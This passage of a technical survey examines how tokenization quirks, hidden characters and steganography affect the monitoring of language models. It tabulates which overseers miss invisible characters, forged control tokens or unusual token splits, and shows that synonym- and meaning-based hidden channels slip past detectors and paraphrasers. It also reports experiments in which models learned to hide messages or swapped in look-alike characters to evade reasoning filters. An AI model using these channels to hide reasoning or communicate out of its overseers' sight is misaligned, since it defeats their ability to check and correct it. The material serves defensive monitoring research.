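Companies running a model they have already tested and approved can add or remove GlitchPatch's table without changing the model, whereas the other methods need access to the model's weights or activations.

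### Reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues cite user reports as evidence that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. For GPT-6, they cite a bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Models can also get stuck repeating ordinary words, so a loop alone is weak evidence of a faulty vocabulary entry.

The Claude report *Opus 5 Glitch Text* concerns a short phrase that refers to text below it when no such text follows. Claude often invented the missing text, including whole conversations between a user and an assistant. The report's initial suspicion was a leak of other people's prompts, but it concludes that the model was completing what looked like an unfinished prompt. When the phrase mentioned a proof or a story, Claude wrote one, so it evidently understood the words. Some readers found that the exact punctuation mattered. Punctuation does change the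 tokens, but none of these readers identified an under-trained token. One reader attributed the behaviour to confusion about roles, which fits the evidence better.

### Gambling advertisements in ChatGPT's output

Text written by OpenAI's models provides stronger evidence of trouble with vocabulary entries. 爱范儿 dates the first reports to January 2026, when Chinese gambling phrases began to appear in the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 described finding them in files the agent had edited. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer using GPT-5.2 reported gambling advertisements in place of a tool call. ChatGPT could not translate the Chinese text when the developer pasted it back.

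OpenAI acknowledged the problem in July and said it expected future model updates to fix it. In August, the phrases began to appear in the titles ChatGPT gives conversations. They had become less common by September.

爱范儿 suggests that the model writing the titles sometimes fails to produce the control token that ends its answer, and then continues with some of the many junk tokens it never learned to use. Some faulty titles contain fragments of the model's reasoning after a complete title, which supports the first half of this explanation.

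The second half is less convincing. According to Land and Bartolo, training makes a token that is never correct extremely unlikely in the output, so a model should be very unlikely to write a completely untrained phrase. The high norms in gpt-oss also suggest that some of these phrases did appear in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of objectionable vocabulary in a small Qwen model and attributes them to text that appeared too often in training, whereas glitch tokens usually result from text that appeared too rarely.

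GlitchPatch would not stop these advertisements, because it changes only a model's input tokens. 爱范儿 proposes checking each title before users see it, or building a clean vocabulary, which would require retraining the model. Serving software could also block the junk tokens, much as canonical generation blocks non-canonical ones, but the model could still produce the same phrases from shorter tokens.

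## What monitors and filters see, and what they miss

Reviewers who see only the readable text miss part of what a model processes, but how much this matters depends on the fault. If someone splits a harmful request into unusual tokens, a reviewer can't see the unusual split but can still read the request and the model's answer. An invisible instruction is worse because the reviewer can't see what it tells the model to do.

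For unusual splits, no amount of training can close the gap. If two token sequences t₁ and t₂ decode to the same text, then any monitor m that works only on text receives the same input for both:

m(decode(t₁)) = m(decode(t₂))

A monitor that reads only text has to classify two tokenizations of the same string the same way, even if the model refuses one and answers the other. Invisible characters, by contrast, are part of the text, so a monitor that checks code points can find them.

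| Overseer | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Forged control tokens | Unusual splits | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | no | rarely | the marker's text, not its id | no | only as an odd word |
| String filter | yes, if its rules cover them | with a table of look-alikes | the marker's text, not its id | no | with a list of strings |
| Guard model with its own tokenizer | sometimes | sometimes | the marker's text, not its id | no | rarely |
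| Monitor of decoded reasoning | only if it checks code points | only if it checks code points | the marker's text, not its id | no | only through odd wording |
| Monitor of token ids | yes | with a table of look-alikes | yes, if it knows where the template put markers | yes | with a list for that model |
| Activation probe | only through their effects | only through their effects | only through their effects | only through their effects | only through their effects |

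Experiments have demonstrated several of these gaps. Invisible instructions changed models' answers, retokenized requests weakened refusals, and forged control tokens changed agents' behaviour while leaving identical text in the logs. Other gaps follow from how the software works. For example, a guard model that receives text applies the canonical tokenization, so it can't detect that the main model received a different one.

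A guard that checks the text receives the harmful request in ordinary tokens, so a token split that weakens the main model's refusal shouldn't affect the guard's judgment. Giving the guard the main model's token ids instead could expose both to the same attack. One could test this directly by retokenizing the requests sent to a model while a separate guard checks their text.

### The round-trip test

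A monitor with access to the ids can find unusual splits with the round-trip test. In symbols, a sequence t passes if

encode(decode(t)) = t

The passing example below comes from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), and the failing one is the three-piece "thanks" from GPT-2.

| Tokenizer | Ids t | decode(t) | encode(decode(t)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 19, 13 | 4. | 19, 13 | pass |
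| GPT-2 | 12898, 77, 591 | thanks | 27547 | fail |

Comparing only token counts would miss some failures. For example, a model may write "HAVING" as two tokens, H and AVING, while the tokenizer splits it into a different two, HAV and ING.

Passing the check means only that the text was split in the canonical way. Text with invisible characters can pass, and so can glitch tokens that the tokenizer normally produces. A forged control token usually passes too, because the default tokenizer turns the marker's text back into the same reserved id. To catch the forgery, a monitor has to compare the control tokens in the sequence with those that the chat template inserted.

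A failure also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. A reply can fail if it stops halfway through a multi-byte character, and text can fail if the tokenizer normalizes it. Models also write non-canonical tokens by accident. In Chatzi and colleagues' tests on German text, this happened most often on mathematics problems, in 22% of Llama's outputs and 29% of Qwen's. In longer translations by a GPT-4o model, when a word first appeared in a non-canonical split, it kept that split in every later appearance in 88% of cases. One accidental split can therefore produce many mismatches, so a monitor should count the distinct words affected.

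The test is more informative when mismatches are far more common than usual. Across four models altered by the *FragToken* attack, replies contained 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens as the canonical encodings of the same text. The ratio for the original models was 1.00. In one experiment with 50 prompts, an altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original, although its visible replies were 10.3% shorter.

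Five existing checks for unnatural prompts, repeated phrases and signs of looping did not distinguish the modified model from the original. Together they flagged 18% of the modified model's cases and 22% of the original's. None compared the token ids with a fresh encoding of the text, which would have revealed the difference immediately.

### Retokenization drift in agent training

Developers who train agents have run into the same problem by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the token choices that led to good results more likely. The training program therefore needs the exact ids that the model produced. Agent software usually exchanges text with the serving program, so developers often rebuild the ids from stored text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* uses the term "retokenization drift" for the resulting mismatches and gives three causes:

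- The tokenizer splits a word differently from the model, as with "HAVING".
- A parser converts a tool call into structured data, and software later writes it out with different spacing.
- Different programs use different chat templates for the same model.

Only the first cause necessarily leaves the text unchanged. A tool-call parser may also correct errors in the model's output. The rebuilt transcript then contains no evidence of the model's mistake, and training can't correct it.

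Templates can remove whole passages. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) explains that the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Some agent programs insert user messages in the middle of a task, for instance to return the output of a command, and each one can cause the template to drop more of the earlier reasoning. A reviewer with only the final prompt would then lack the reasoning behind the agent's earlier actions, which is a more serious loss for oversight than a change in how the text is split into tokens.

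Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning* found that training on rebuilt token ids was less stable and less accurate than training on saved ones. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the prompt and reply ids along with the text. Hugging Face recommends keeping the original ids in one growing list and never re-encoding decoded text. The software then needs to tokenize only each new tool result, provided that adding it doesn't change how the template writes earlier messages. In Hugging Face's test, 18 of 19 model families met this condition. Qwen3 didn't because its template removes an empty reasoning block when a tool result follows, which a one-line change fixes.

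LMSYS also checks its saved token ids after each run. Its software encodes the whole conversation again, requires the markers between messages to match, and compares the text between them. It treats different splits of the same text into tokens as harmless, which makes sense for training because the trainer already has the ids the model used, but a different split may be the attack a safety monitor needs to catch.

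LMSYS tolerates small differences in the model's own text but none in the markers or other messages, because software produces the markers and other messages predictably. A safety monitor could apply the same principle to token splits. It would investigate any failed round trip in a prompt that the standard tokenizer encoded, but treat an occasional failure in the model's own output as normal.

### Auditing token counts

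Most customers of commercial models can't run these checks. The GPT-5, Gemini and Claude services that Chatzi and colleagues tested returned the text and the number of tokens but not the token ids. The missing ids also matter when customers pay by the token.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The text is consistent with both tokenizations, so the customer can't prove which one the model generated. Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, which removes the incentive to misreport but would not show a safety reviewer which token ids the model produced.

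Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test for an auditor who has access to the model's next-token probabilities. The auditor sends a series of prompts. For each reply i, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts this estimate from the reported count to get Eᵢ. A running score M starts at 1 and changes with each reply:

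Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ)

The constant λ controls how strongly the score reacts. It has to be small enough that the factor in brackets never becomes negative for an honest provider. The auditor flags the provider if M exceeds 20. For an honest provider, the differences average out to zero, so M does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%.

For one Llama model, λ was 0.07. If every reply showed one extra token, M would grow by 7% each time and pass 20 after 45 replies. With three extra tokens per reply, it would pass 20 after 16. Real replies vary more, and the test needed up to about 70 replies to detect the simulated dishonest providers. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits of each of three models.

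This test checks only the number of tokens, so a provider could pass by reporting the right number of tokens with the wrong ids. The test also requires much more than the text. Whether an auditor could do something useful with only the tokenizer is still an open question.

### Guard models with different tokenizers

A guard model and the model it protects can split the same text very differently. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, generated 100 random token sequences for DeBERTa, a small text classifier, and re-encoded them with the tokenizer of the guard model Llama Guard 3. This produced 1.73 times as many tokens on average, so a sequence of 20 tokens became about 35. Random sequences contain few of the common words that most tokenizers keep whole, so the difference is probably smaller for ordinary sentences.

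Leong also tested Llama Guard on 50 harmful prompts with added text that made DeBERTa classify them as safe. Llama Guard classified none of them as safe. Leong suggests that different token boundaries may hinder this kind of transfer, but did not test the idea.

Another of Leong's results counts against tokenization as the main explanation. Llama Guard and Text-Moderation each checked 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa had passed. Llama Guard's score differed from DeBERTa's enough to raise an alarm on 37 of them. Text-Moderation's did on 46, even though it has the same underlying architecture as DeBERTa and presumably the same tokenizer. Adding a second classifier evidently helps even without a different tokenizer. Testing the hypothesis properly would require classifiers that differ only in their tokenizers.

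A guard model with a fixed limit on input length may also reach that limit before the main model does if its tokenizer splits text more finely. The guard would then approve a message after checking only part of it. Leong's experiments had a similar problem with a character limit. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 long examples the classifiers received only harmless text from around the harmful passage.

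Output limits can also make a monitor fail without anyone noticing. Leong used reasoning models as monitors and limited each to 16 tokens for its hidden reasoning and score combined. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because the reasoning used up the tokens. Software that converts an empty reply into a default score would hide this failure. With o3, the limit had to be 46 tokens for half of the harmless prompts to receive a valid score, and 117 for half of the harmful prompts with attack text.

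### Counting characters per token

Tokenizers can also help detect disguised text. They learn common strings from ordinary writing, so they split ciphers and other encodings into more and shorter tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this in a filter that divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is too low.

In one of their examples, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so it accepts the original and flags the enciphered version.

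Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, including reversed text and binary. They chose a separate threshold, between 2.69 and 2.92, for each of four tokenizers. The filter classified 99.7 to 99.9% of all prompts correctly and worked on texts as short as about three tokens. For partly encoded prompts, they apply the same test to a small window that moves along the text.

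The high accuracy partly reflects a data set in which about five of every six prompts were encoded. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for each of four encodings when each was compared separately with the ordinary prompts. The identical figures suggest that nearly all the errors were false alarms, affecting about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary prompts a day would get about 8,000 false alarms. If it also received 100 encoded prompts, only about one alarm in 80 would be correct. The filter is therefore better suited to selecting prompts for a closer check than to blocking them.

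False alarms are a larger problem in other languages. Zychlinski and Kainan report that the method is much worse at telling encoded prompts from ordinary Chinese or Arabic. The problem would probably be worse still for Kannada with Qwen3's tokenizer, which averages close to one character per token in that language, far below the threshold of 2.69.

Their remedy first uses GPT-2's older tokenizer to identify such scripts. This tokenizer often splits a Chinese character into several tokens, each of which produces at least one character when decoded alone. The three characters of 你好吗 become six tokens, so the separately decoded pieces contain at least six characters. For English, the total length of the pieces equals the length of the text. A ratio of decoded length to original length above 1 therefore indicates another script, and the system can exempt that text from the English threshold.

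This removes false alarms on those scripts but leaves disguised text in them unchecked. It may also do little for languages such as Hungarian and Turkish, which use mostly Latin letters but have words that tokenizers often split into several pieces. The accuracy figures cover only English prompts, so each of these languages would need its own threshold and test.

The filter can also miss retokenized text if it encodes the text itself, because it then counts canonical tokens. If it instead counts the ids that the model received, heavy splitting lowers the result, as a cipher does.

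### Reasoning text and activations

Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that this reasoning has to pass through discrete token ids. The ids could contain a little more information than the decoded text.

No published study appears to compare raw token ids with decoded text in models' reasoning. Chatzi and colleagues' result on German mathematics problems is the nearest evidence, but it shows only that non-canonical tokens are common in some models' output, not whether they mean anything. Researchers could save the ids of an open model's reasoning, apply the round-trip test, and check whether the unusual splits help predict the model's answers. This could also provide evidence on whether models could use splits to pass hidden messages.

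Larger gaps in reasoning oversight are unrelated to tokenization. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and checked whether their reasoning and final answers acknowledged the influence. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the final answer did not. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged it.

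Even a perfect record of the token ids can miss some of a model's reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that models can work on a problem while processing meaningless filler such as rows of dots. Filler raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 46%. The ids in such a passage match the text exactly, and both look empty, but intermediate results could be recovered from the model's activations at those positions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), extra filler also let Claude Opus 4.5 pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task. The setting was artificial, and the paper does not claim that filler would get past a monitor in realistic use.

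Activations therefore contain information that text and ids lack, but a probe detects only the patterns it has learned. Wolf and colleagues' refusal probe missed most harmful requests under adversarial retokenization. A probe can also fail without warning. Leong cites a study in which small changes in a model's internal representations destroyed the accuracy of safety classifiers built on them, while the classifiers' confidence stayed high. Developers should retest a probe after every change to the model and include text with unusual token splits in the test. Investigators still need the original text and ids to find the cause of an alarm, because a probe's score doesn't show it.

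### What to store and test

The following checks are inferences from these faults and have not been tested together as one system.

1. **Store the raw bytes and the token ids.** The record should include the ids that the model received and those it produced, along with the versions of the tokenizer and chat template. Microsoft's Agent-lightning already stores both messages and ids when the serving program provides them. At four bytes per id, the 128 tokens of Zychlinski and Kainan's English passage would take 512 bytes, compared with a little over 600 for the text, so the log would nearly double in size before compression.
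2. **Compare the raw text with a normalized copy.** A difference is often innocent, but it tells reviewers where to look. The comparison should use the same version of Unicode as the model's tokenizer.
3. **Escape invisible characters in the copy that human reviewers read.**
4. **Check the ids.** The round-trip test covers unusual splits, and a comparison with the template covers forged control tokens. Prompts and outputs need separate limits for mismatches.
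5. **Test that the guard and the model handle Unicode alike.** Developers can send the same harmless strings through both paths and compare the code points that reach each tokenizer and those that remain after any normalization inside it. The set should include é in both forms, full-width letters, Persian words with non-joiners, and flag emoji. It should also include long texts, to check that both models receive the ending.

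The fifth check should cover the whole path, including any change to the text after the filter runs. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) similarly advises treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system has classified it again.

Developers also need to calibrate alarm thresholds on traffic like their own. Leong used one collection of harmless prompts to calibrate a monitor that detects changes in a classifier's scores, and on that collection it raised false alarms 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 23.4% on a mixture that also included code, creative writing and longer conversations, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on representative traffic. An alarm threshold for round-trip failures would also need to be calibrated on representative traffic, because these failures are more common in some languages and models than in others.

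Companies that run their own models can do all five checks. Customers of a service that returns only text can store and inspect the characters they send and receive, but they depend on the provider to check the token IDs.

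## Hidden messages between models

Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Two AI agents that exchange text under supervision could use it to pass information without their monitor noticing, and a single model could use it to hide part of its reasoning. Checks on characters and token ids catch only some of these messages, because others are hidden in the choice of words or the meaning of the text.

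### Three carriers

A hidden message can use invisible characters, choices among tokens or words, or patterns of meaning, such as which facts a summary mentions. The defences that work depend on which of these the message uses.

| Carrier | Depends on tokenization? | After Unicode normalization (the four forms) | After decoding and re-encoding | After ordinary paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | no | survives | survives | usually lost |
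| Choice of tokens | yes | survives if the text is unchanged | sometimes corrupted | lost |
| Choice of words | no | survives | survives | often lost |
| Patterns of meaning | no | survives | survives | usually survives |

Only stripping reliably removes invisible characters, though a paraphraser writes new text and would normally leave them out.

A message hidden in a model's choice of tokens depends on the tokenizer, because the receiver has to recover the exact tokens that the sender chose. The tokenizer doesn't matter if the message is hidden in the choice of words, since the receiver only needs to read them. Messages hidden in patterns of meaning are the hardest to remove, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

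A sender who controls the token ids could also hide a message in how the text is split. Decoding the ids to text would destroy the message, and the round-trip test would detect the unusual splits.

### Why re-encoding corrupts token-level messages

The retokenization drift that disturbs agent training can also corrupt a hidden message. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) show how:

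1. The sender's model writes "nobody" as two tokens, "no" and "body".
2. The receiver gets only the text, which its tokenizer turns into one token.
3. To interpret the next token, the receiver has to reproduce the probabilities that the sender's model computed at that point. Those probabilities depend on all the earlier tokens, which no longer match.
4. The receiver may therefore misread the next part of the message, and the parts after it.

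Such mismatches are rare per token but common in long texts. In English text from Llama-2-7B, they affected about 0.2% of tokens but appeared in 3.9% of 25-token texts and 53.0% of 400-token texts. The last figure is close to the 55% or so expected if each token had an independent 0.2% risk (1 − 0.998^400). When Yan and Murawaki hid 128 random bits in each text, the extraction error rate was about 10% for Llama, 7% for Qwen2.5 in Chinese, and 5% for a Japanese model.

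One mismatch often causes several errors. *TI-StegoAlign* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,979 transmissions and found that 45.3% of those with a mismatch had at least three wrong bits after the first. The paper's training method reduces such errors, and the receiver recovered every bit correctly in the paper's tests.

Overseers therefore can't rely on these errors to disrupt hidden messages. Canonical generation helps a reviewer recover the exact tokens a model wrote, but it would help the receiver of a hidden message do the same.

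### Detecting and removing messages

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, tested a defence that checks a model's replies before anyone receives them. They collected 160 ordinary replies from two models with about 7 billion parameters each, then made versions that hid messages in invisible characters, token choices or synonyms. The 160 originals and the 423 versions that worked gave them 583 texts.

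The token channel has much more capacity than the synonym channel. One reply of 67 tokens carried 67 bits through token choices but only 2 through synonyms. At eight bits per character, 67 bits can spell eight letters, while 2 bits can only select one of four messages agreed in advance. However, while a synonym can fit the sentence perfectly, the token channel sometimes forces the model to use unlikely tokens, and some of its replies contained misspellings and stray capitals.

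A scanner found every text that hid a message in invisible characters. For messages hidden in other ways, a classifier used measures such as the probability two other language models assigned to the text. Given one text with a hidden message and one without, it would rank the text with the message as more suspicious 98.6% of the time if the message was hidden in token choices, but only 72.5% of the time if it was hidden in synonyms, compared with 50% for guessing.

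The defence removes hidden messages by either cleaning or rewriting the reply. Cleaning applies NFC and deletes invisible formatting characters, while rewriting uses a small language model to paraphrase the reply. Cleaning blocked every message hidden in invisible characters and none of the others. The table covers 104 replies for which all three channels worked. It compares always applying the right method with applying it only after detection, using either a sensitive threshold or one set to avoid false alarms.

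| | Always applied | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters: messages blocked | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Token choices: messages blocked | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonyms: messages blocked | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Ordinary replies altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

When the system rewrote every message, it stopped all but one of the synonym messages. When it rewrote only what the cautious detector flagged, it stopped just one, because the detector missed almost all of them. A better rewriter would not fix this. The system still blocked half of all messages with the cautious detector, so the overall rate does not show the near-total failure on synonyms.

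"Blocked" means the receiver couldn't recover the whole message, so part of a blocked message might still get through. There was little sign of this for token choices. After rewriting, 49.6% of the bits the decoder returned were correct, about the same as guessing.

Dimgba and Williams also simulated an attacker who could switch channels after a failure. Over 48 replies, this attacker delivered 19 bits in the final round, compared with 10 for one who never switched. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but all the successful messages used synonyms, which fits the detector's known weakness.

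### The steganographic gap

Detectors of this kind look for unusual text, but a hidden message can look entirely normal. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, instead measure how much the text helps someone who knows the code. They compare a receiver who knows it with a "sentinel", an observer of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the text:

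I(receiver) = U(receiver, with text) − U(receiver, without text)

I(sentinel) = U(sentinel, with text) − U(sentinel, without text)

steganographic gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

U is the best score the receiver or the sentinel can achieve, such as the percentage of correct answers. A positive gap means the text contains task-relevant information that only the receiver can use. Dividing the gap by I(receiver) gives the share of the text's usefulness that the sentinel can't access.

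One test used models trained to track coin flips with codewords. Reading its own reasoning raised one model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text raised the accuracy of a model that knew two of the four codewords by 37 points, a gap of 15 points, or 29% of the first model's gain. For a model that knew none of the codewords, the gap was 92% of that gain.

Anwar and colleagues also tested the measure on summaries of loan applications. They trained a model to write summaries that secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality, and to use that signal to predict the loan decision. Nationality fully determined the decisions, while the financial facts alone predicted them correctly only about 70% of the time. They built six channels for the signal, two each in formatting, wording and meaning. The informed receiver predicted every decision correctly on all six channels, beating the uninformed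 observer by 27 to 52 points.

The largest gap is partly an artefact of the observer having learned from summaries in a different style, which made it do poorly on the unfamiliar format. When it first rewrote these summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35. An auditor therefore needs to account for the observer's unfamiliarity with the format before treating a gap as evidence of a code.

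In a separate loan test, a model learned to signal openly by writing positively about applicants of one nationality and negatively about those of the other. An untrained model could predict the decision from the tone just as well as the trained model, so there was no positive gap between them.

The measure also depends on choosing the right task. If a message concerns something the auditor doesn't test, or affects the receiver's behaviour only later, the gap can be zero. A receiver could also deliberately do badly on the test. Even so, the measure has an advantage over counting bits, because it gives a large gap for a single bit that decides a loan and no gap for a long but useless message.

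### What paraphrase removes

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence on the same six channels. They instructed a mild paraphraser to preserve all the details and an aggressive one to disrupt every possible channel while keeping the meaning. The table shows the original gap and how often the receiver still predicted the decision correctly after each paraphrase.

| Channel | Original gap (points) | Receiver after mild paraphrase | Receiver after aggressive paraphrase |
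|---|---|---|---|
| Heading style | 52 | 100% | 61% |
| List style | 34 | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of one word | 28 | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 27 | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary raises | 48 | 100% | 95% |
| How it interprets the facts | 28 | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only the signal hidden in grammatical voice. Aggressive paraphrasing disrupted all four channels that used formatting or wording, but barely affected the two that used meaning.

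It also damaged the summaries. An automated comparison flagged 16% as having lost or changed important content, compared with 3% after mild paraphrase. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. Automatic rewriting would be risky for replies that contain figures, code or exact instructions.

Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that messages hidden in patterns of reasoning survived ordinary paraphrasing, but that a paraphraser told what kind of pattern to remove largely closed the channel.

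An auditor can test a paraphraser by measuring the steganographic gap before and after paraphrasing. For the channel that relied on interpreting facts, the gap was 28 points before aggressive paraphrasing and 30 after, so the paraphrasing had not removed the hidden message.

### Subliminal learning

Information can also pass between models that have no agreed code. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits by training on data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, recounts the best-known example. A teacher instructed to prefer owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists comes to prefer owls.

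In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love cats and to let this influence its answers, then had it continue random number sequences. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and trained student models on 100,000 examples. When asked which animal they loved, the students chose cats 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model.

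Students of a teacher that hated cats also named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, so they had apparently learned the topic without the attitude. This varied by trait. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time if their teacher loved it, and 3% of the time if their teacher hated it.

Related traits can transfer too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared groups of 30 traits and found that in 75.3% of cases another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could make a student favour green more strongly than emerald. A test for only the teacher's trait could therefore underestimate the change.

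Filtering the data doesn't prevent this, because nothing in a list of numbers looks wrong. Using different base models for teacher and student helps in some cases, since Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between them. However, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found that a preference for something with its own token can transfer even between models with different starting values.

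Inspecting the trained student is more promising. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student by translating the changes in its weights into the words those changes made more likely.

### Does token entanglement explain it?

Zur and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the vocabulary. They found that making a model more likely to say "owl" also made it more likely to say "087", and that telling a model to love "087" could make it favour owls. They called this token entanglement.

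The idea follows from how a model scores its next token. The score of a token t is

score(t) = h · u(t)

where h is the model's final activation vector and u(t) is the token's row in the output table. If a preference for owls shifts h by a small amount ε in the direction of u(owl), the score of "087" changes by

ε × (u(owl) · u(087))

This is zero only if the two rows are perpendicular, and a large vocabulary has too many rows for every pair to be perpendicular. The larger gpt-oss model has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers each, so at most 2,880 of them can all be perpendicular to one another. A teacher model with a preference for owls might therefore write certain numbers slightly more often, and training on those numbers might raise the student's score for "owl".

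Madl's results support part of this account. Students learned to match a teacher's output probabilities, but training left out the token for the teacher's favourite brand or organisation. The students' probability for that token still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. Making the token's output row perpendicular to those of its closest neighbours almost eliminated the effect, while random changes of the same size did not. The output table clearly mattered in this experiment, but the neighbouring tokens were often related in meaning, unlike owls and numbers.

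This explanation doesn't work for every trait. Madl also transferred sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, after removing the obvious words of agreement and correction from training. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, mainly through the model's internal layers, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

Velmurugan reports that Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer can happen without entanglement. They traced transfer to a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Amjith and colleagues report that leaving these positions out of training mostly removes the effect.

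Velmurugan directly tested the proposed link between animals and numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between an animal's output row and a number's had a correlation of 0.188 with how strongly a prompt with that number favoured the animal. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the correlation was 0.108. Two small Qwen models split numbers into separate digits, so "087" has no single output row. For these models, scoring all the digits in sequence gave correlations of about −0.05 for three-digit numbers.

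These tests prompted models but did not train students, so they can't show what causes subliminal learning. But Amjith and colleagues observed the effect in a larger Qwen3 model, which presumably splits numbers the same way. If so, a number does not need its own token to help carry a trait.

Zhao and Zhong tested how well several explanations predicted transfer in twelve sets of experiments on Qwen2.5. Two measures based on entangled tokens correlated with transfer at between −0.13 and 0.44. They also recorded how the prompt changed the teacher's activations, added that change to an untrained student's activations, and measured the effect on the student's answers. This effect predicted transfer much better, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81.

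Entanglement is therefore real and can carry some single-token preferences, but it is a poor general explanation of subliminal learning. The evidence better supports the view that a trait shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes, and that the student learns a similar shift from those numbers. Changing the tokenizer might weaken some links between tokens but probably wouldn't prevent subliminal learning.

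### What models do without instructions

Most of these experiments don't show a model deciding to hide anything. In *StegoGuard-LM*, separate software inserted the messages. The loan model learned its codes from examples the researchers prepared. In subliminal learning, the teacher is told to express a preference, but nobody asks it to encode one, and the transfer doesn't require any intention to communicate.

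Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, measured how easily models learn to hide information when someone teaches them. They compare three abilities:

- **Hidden messaging:** the model inserts information it already has into ordinary text.
- **Encoded reasoning:** the model works through a problem in an unreadable form, without disguising it.
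- **Steganographic reasoning:** the model works through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else.

A Qwen3.6 model trained by reinforcement learning to track a value with two possible states learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messaging within about 100 training steps. With steganographic reasoning, it recorded only 69% of the intermediate values correctly after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It usually got the first value right, but its accuracy was near chance from the third value onward. The model seemed to work out the first steps internally and write down the results, without using the hidden text to continue the calculation. Training on worked examples was more successful, but models that learned steganographic reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did for messaging.

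On a packing puzzle whose answers involve many arbitrary choices, however, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems when given only instructions and examples, compared with 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. A large Qwen3.5 model learned to use a given code for its calculations even though training rewarded only the final answer. Current models can therefore reason steganographically when the visible task allows enough arbitrary choices.

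Training can encourage concealment without teaching a code. Schulz and colleagues cite experiments by Mathew and colleagues in which models began sending hidden messages when trained against a monitor. Anwar and colleagues describe a study by Skaf and colleagues in which a filter penalised certain characters and words in a small model's reasoning, and the model began replacing them with synonyms, look-alike characters and full-width letters. NFKC would have converted the full-width letters back, but not the synonyms. This is stronger evidence of spontaneous concealment because nobody told the model what to substitute, although training rewarded it for avoiding the filter.

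Evidence from models in ordinary use is much weaker. Schulz and colleagues state that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They suggest that training may put too little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, that models may have too little control over what they write in it, or that steganography may be hard to learn. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, but Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether those words had any hidden function.

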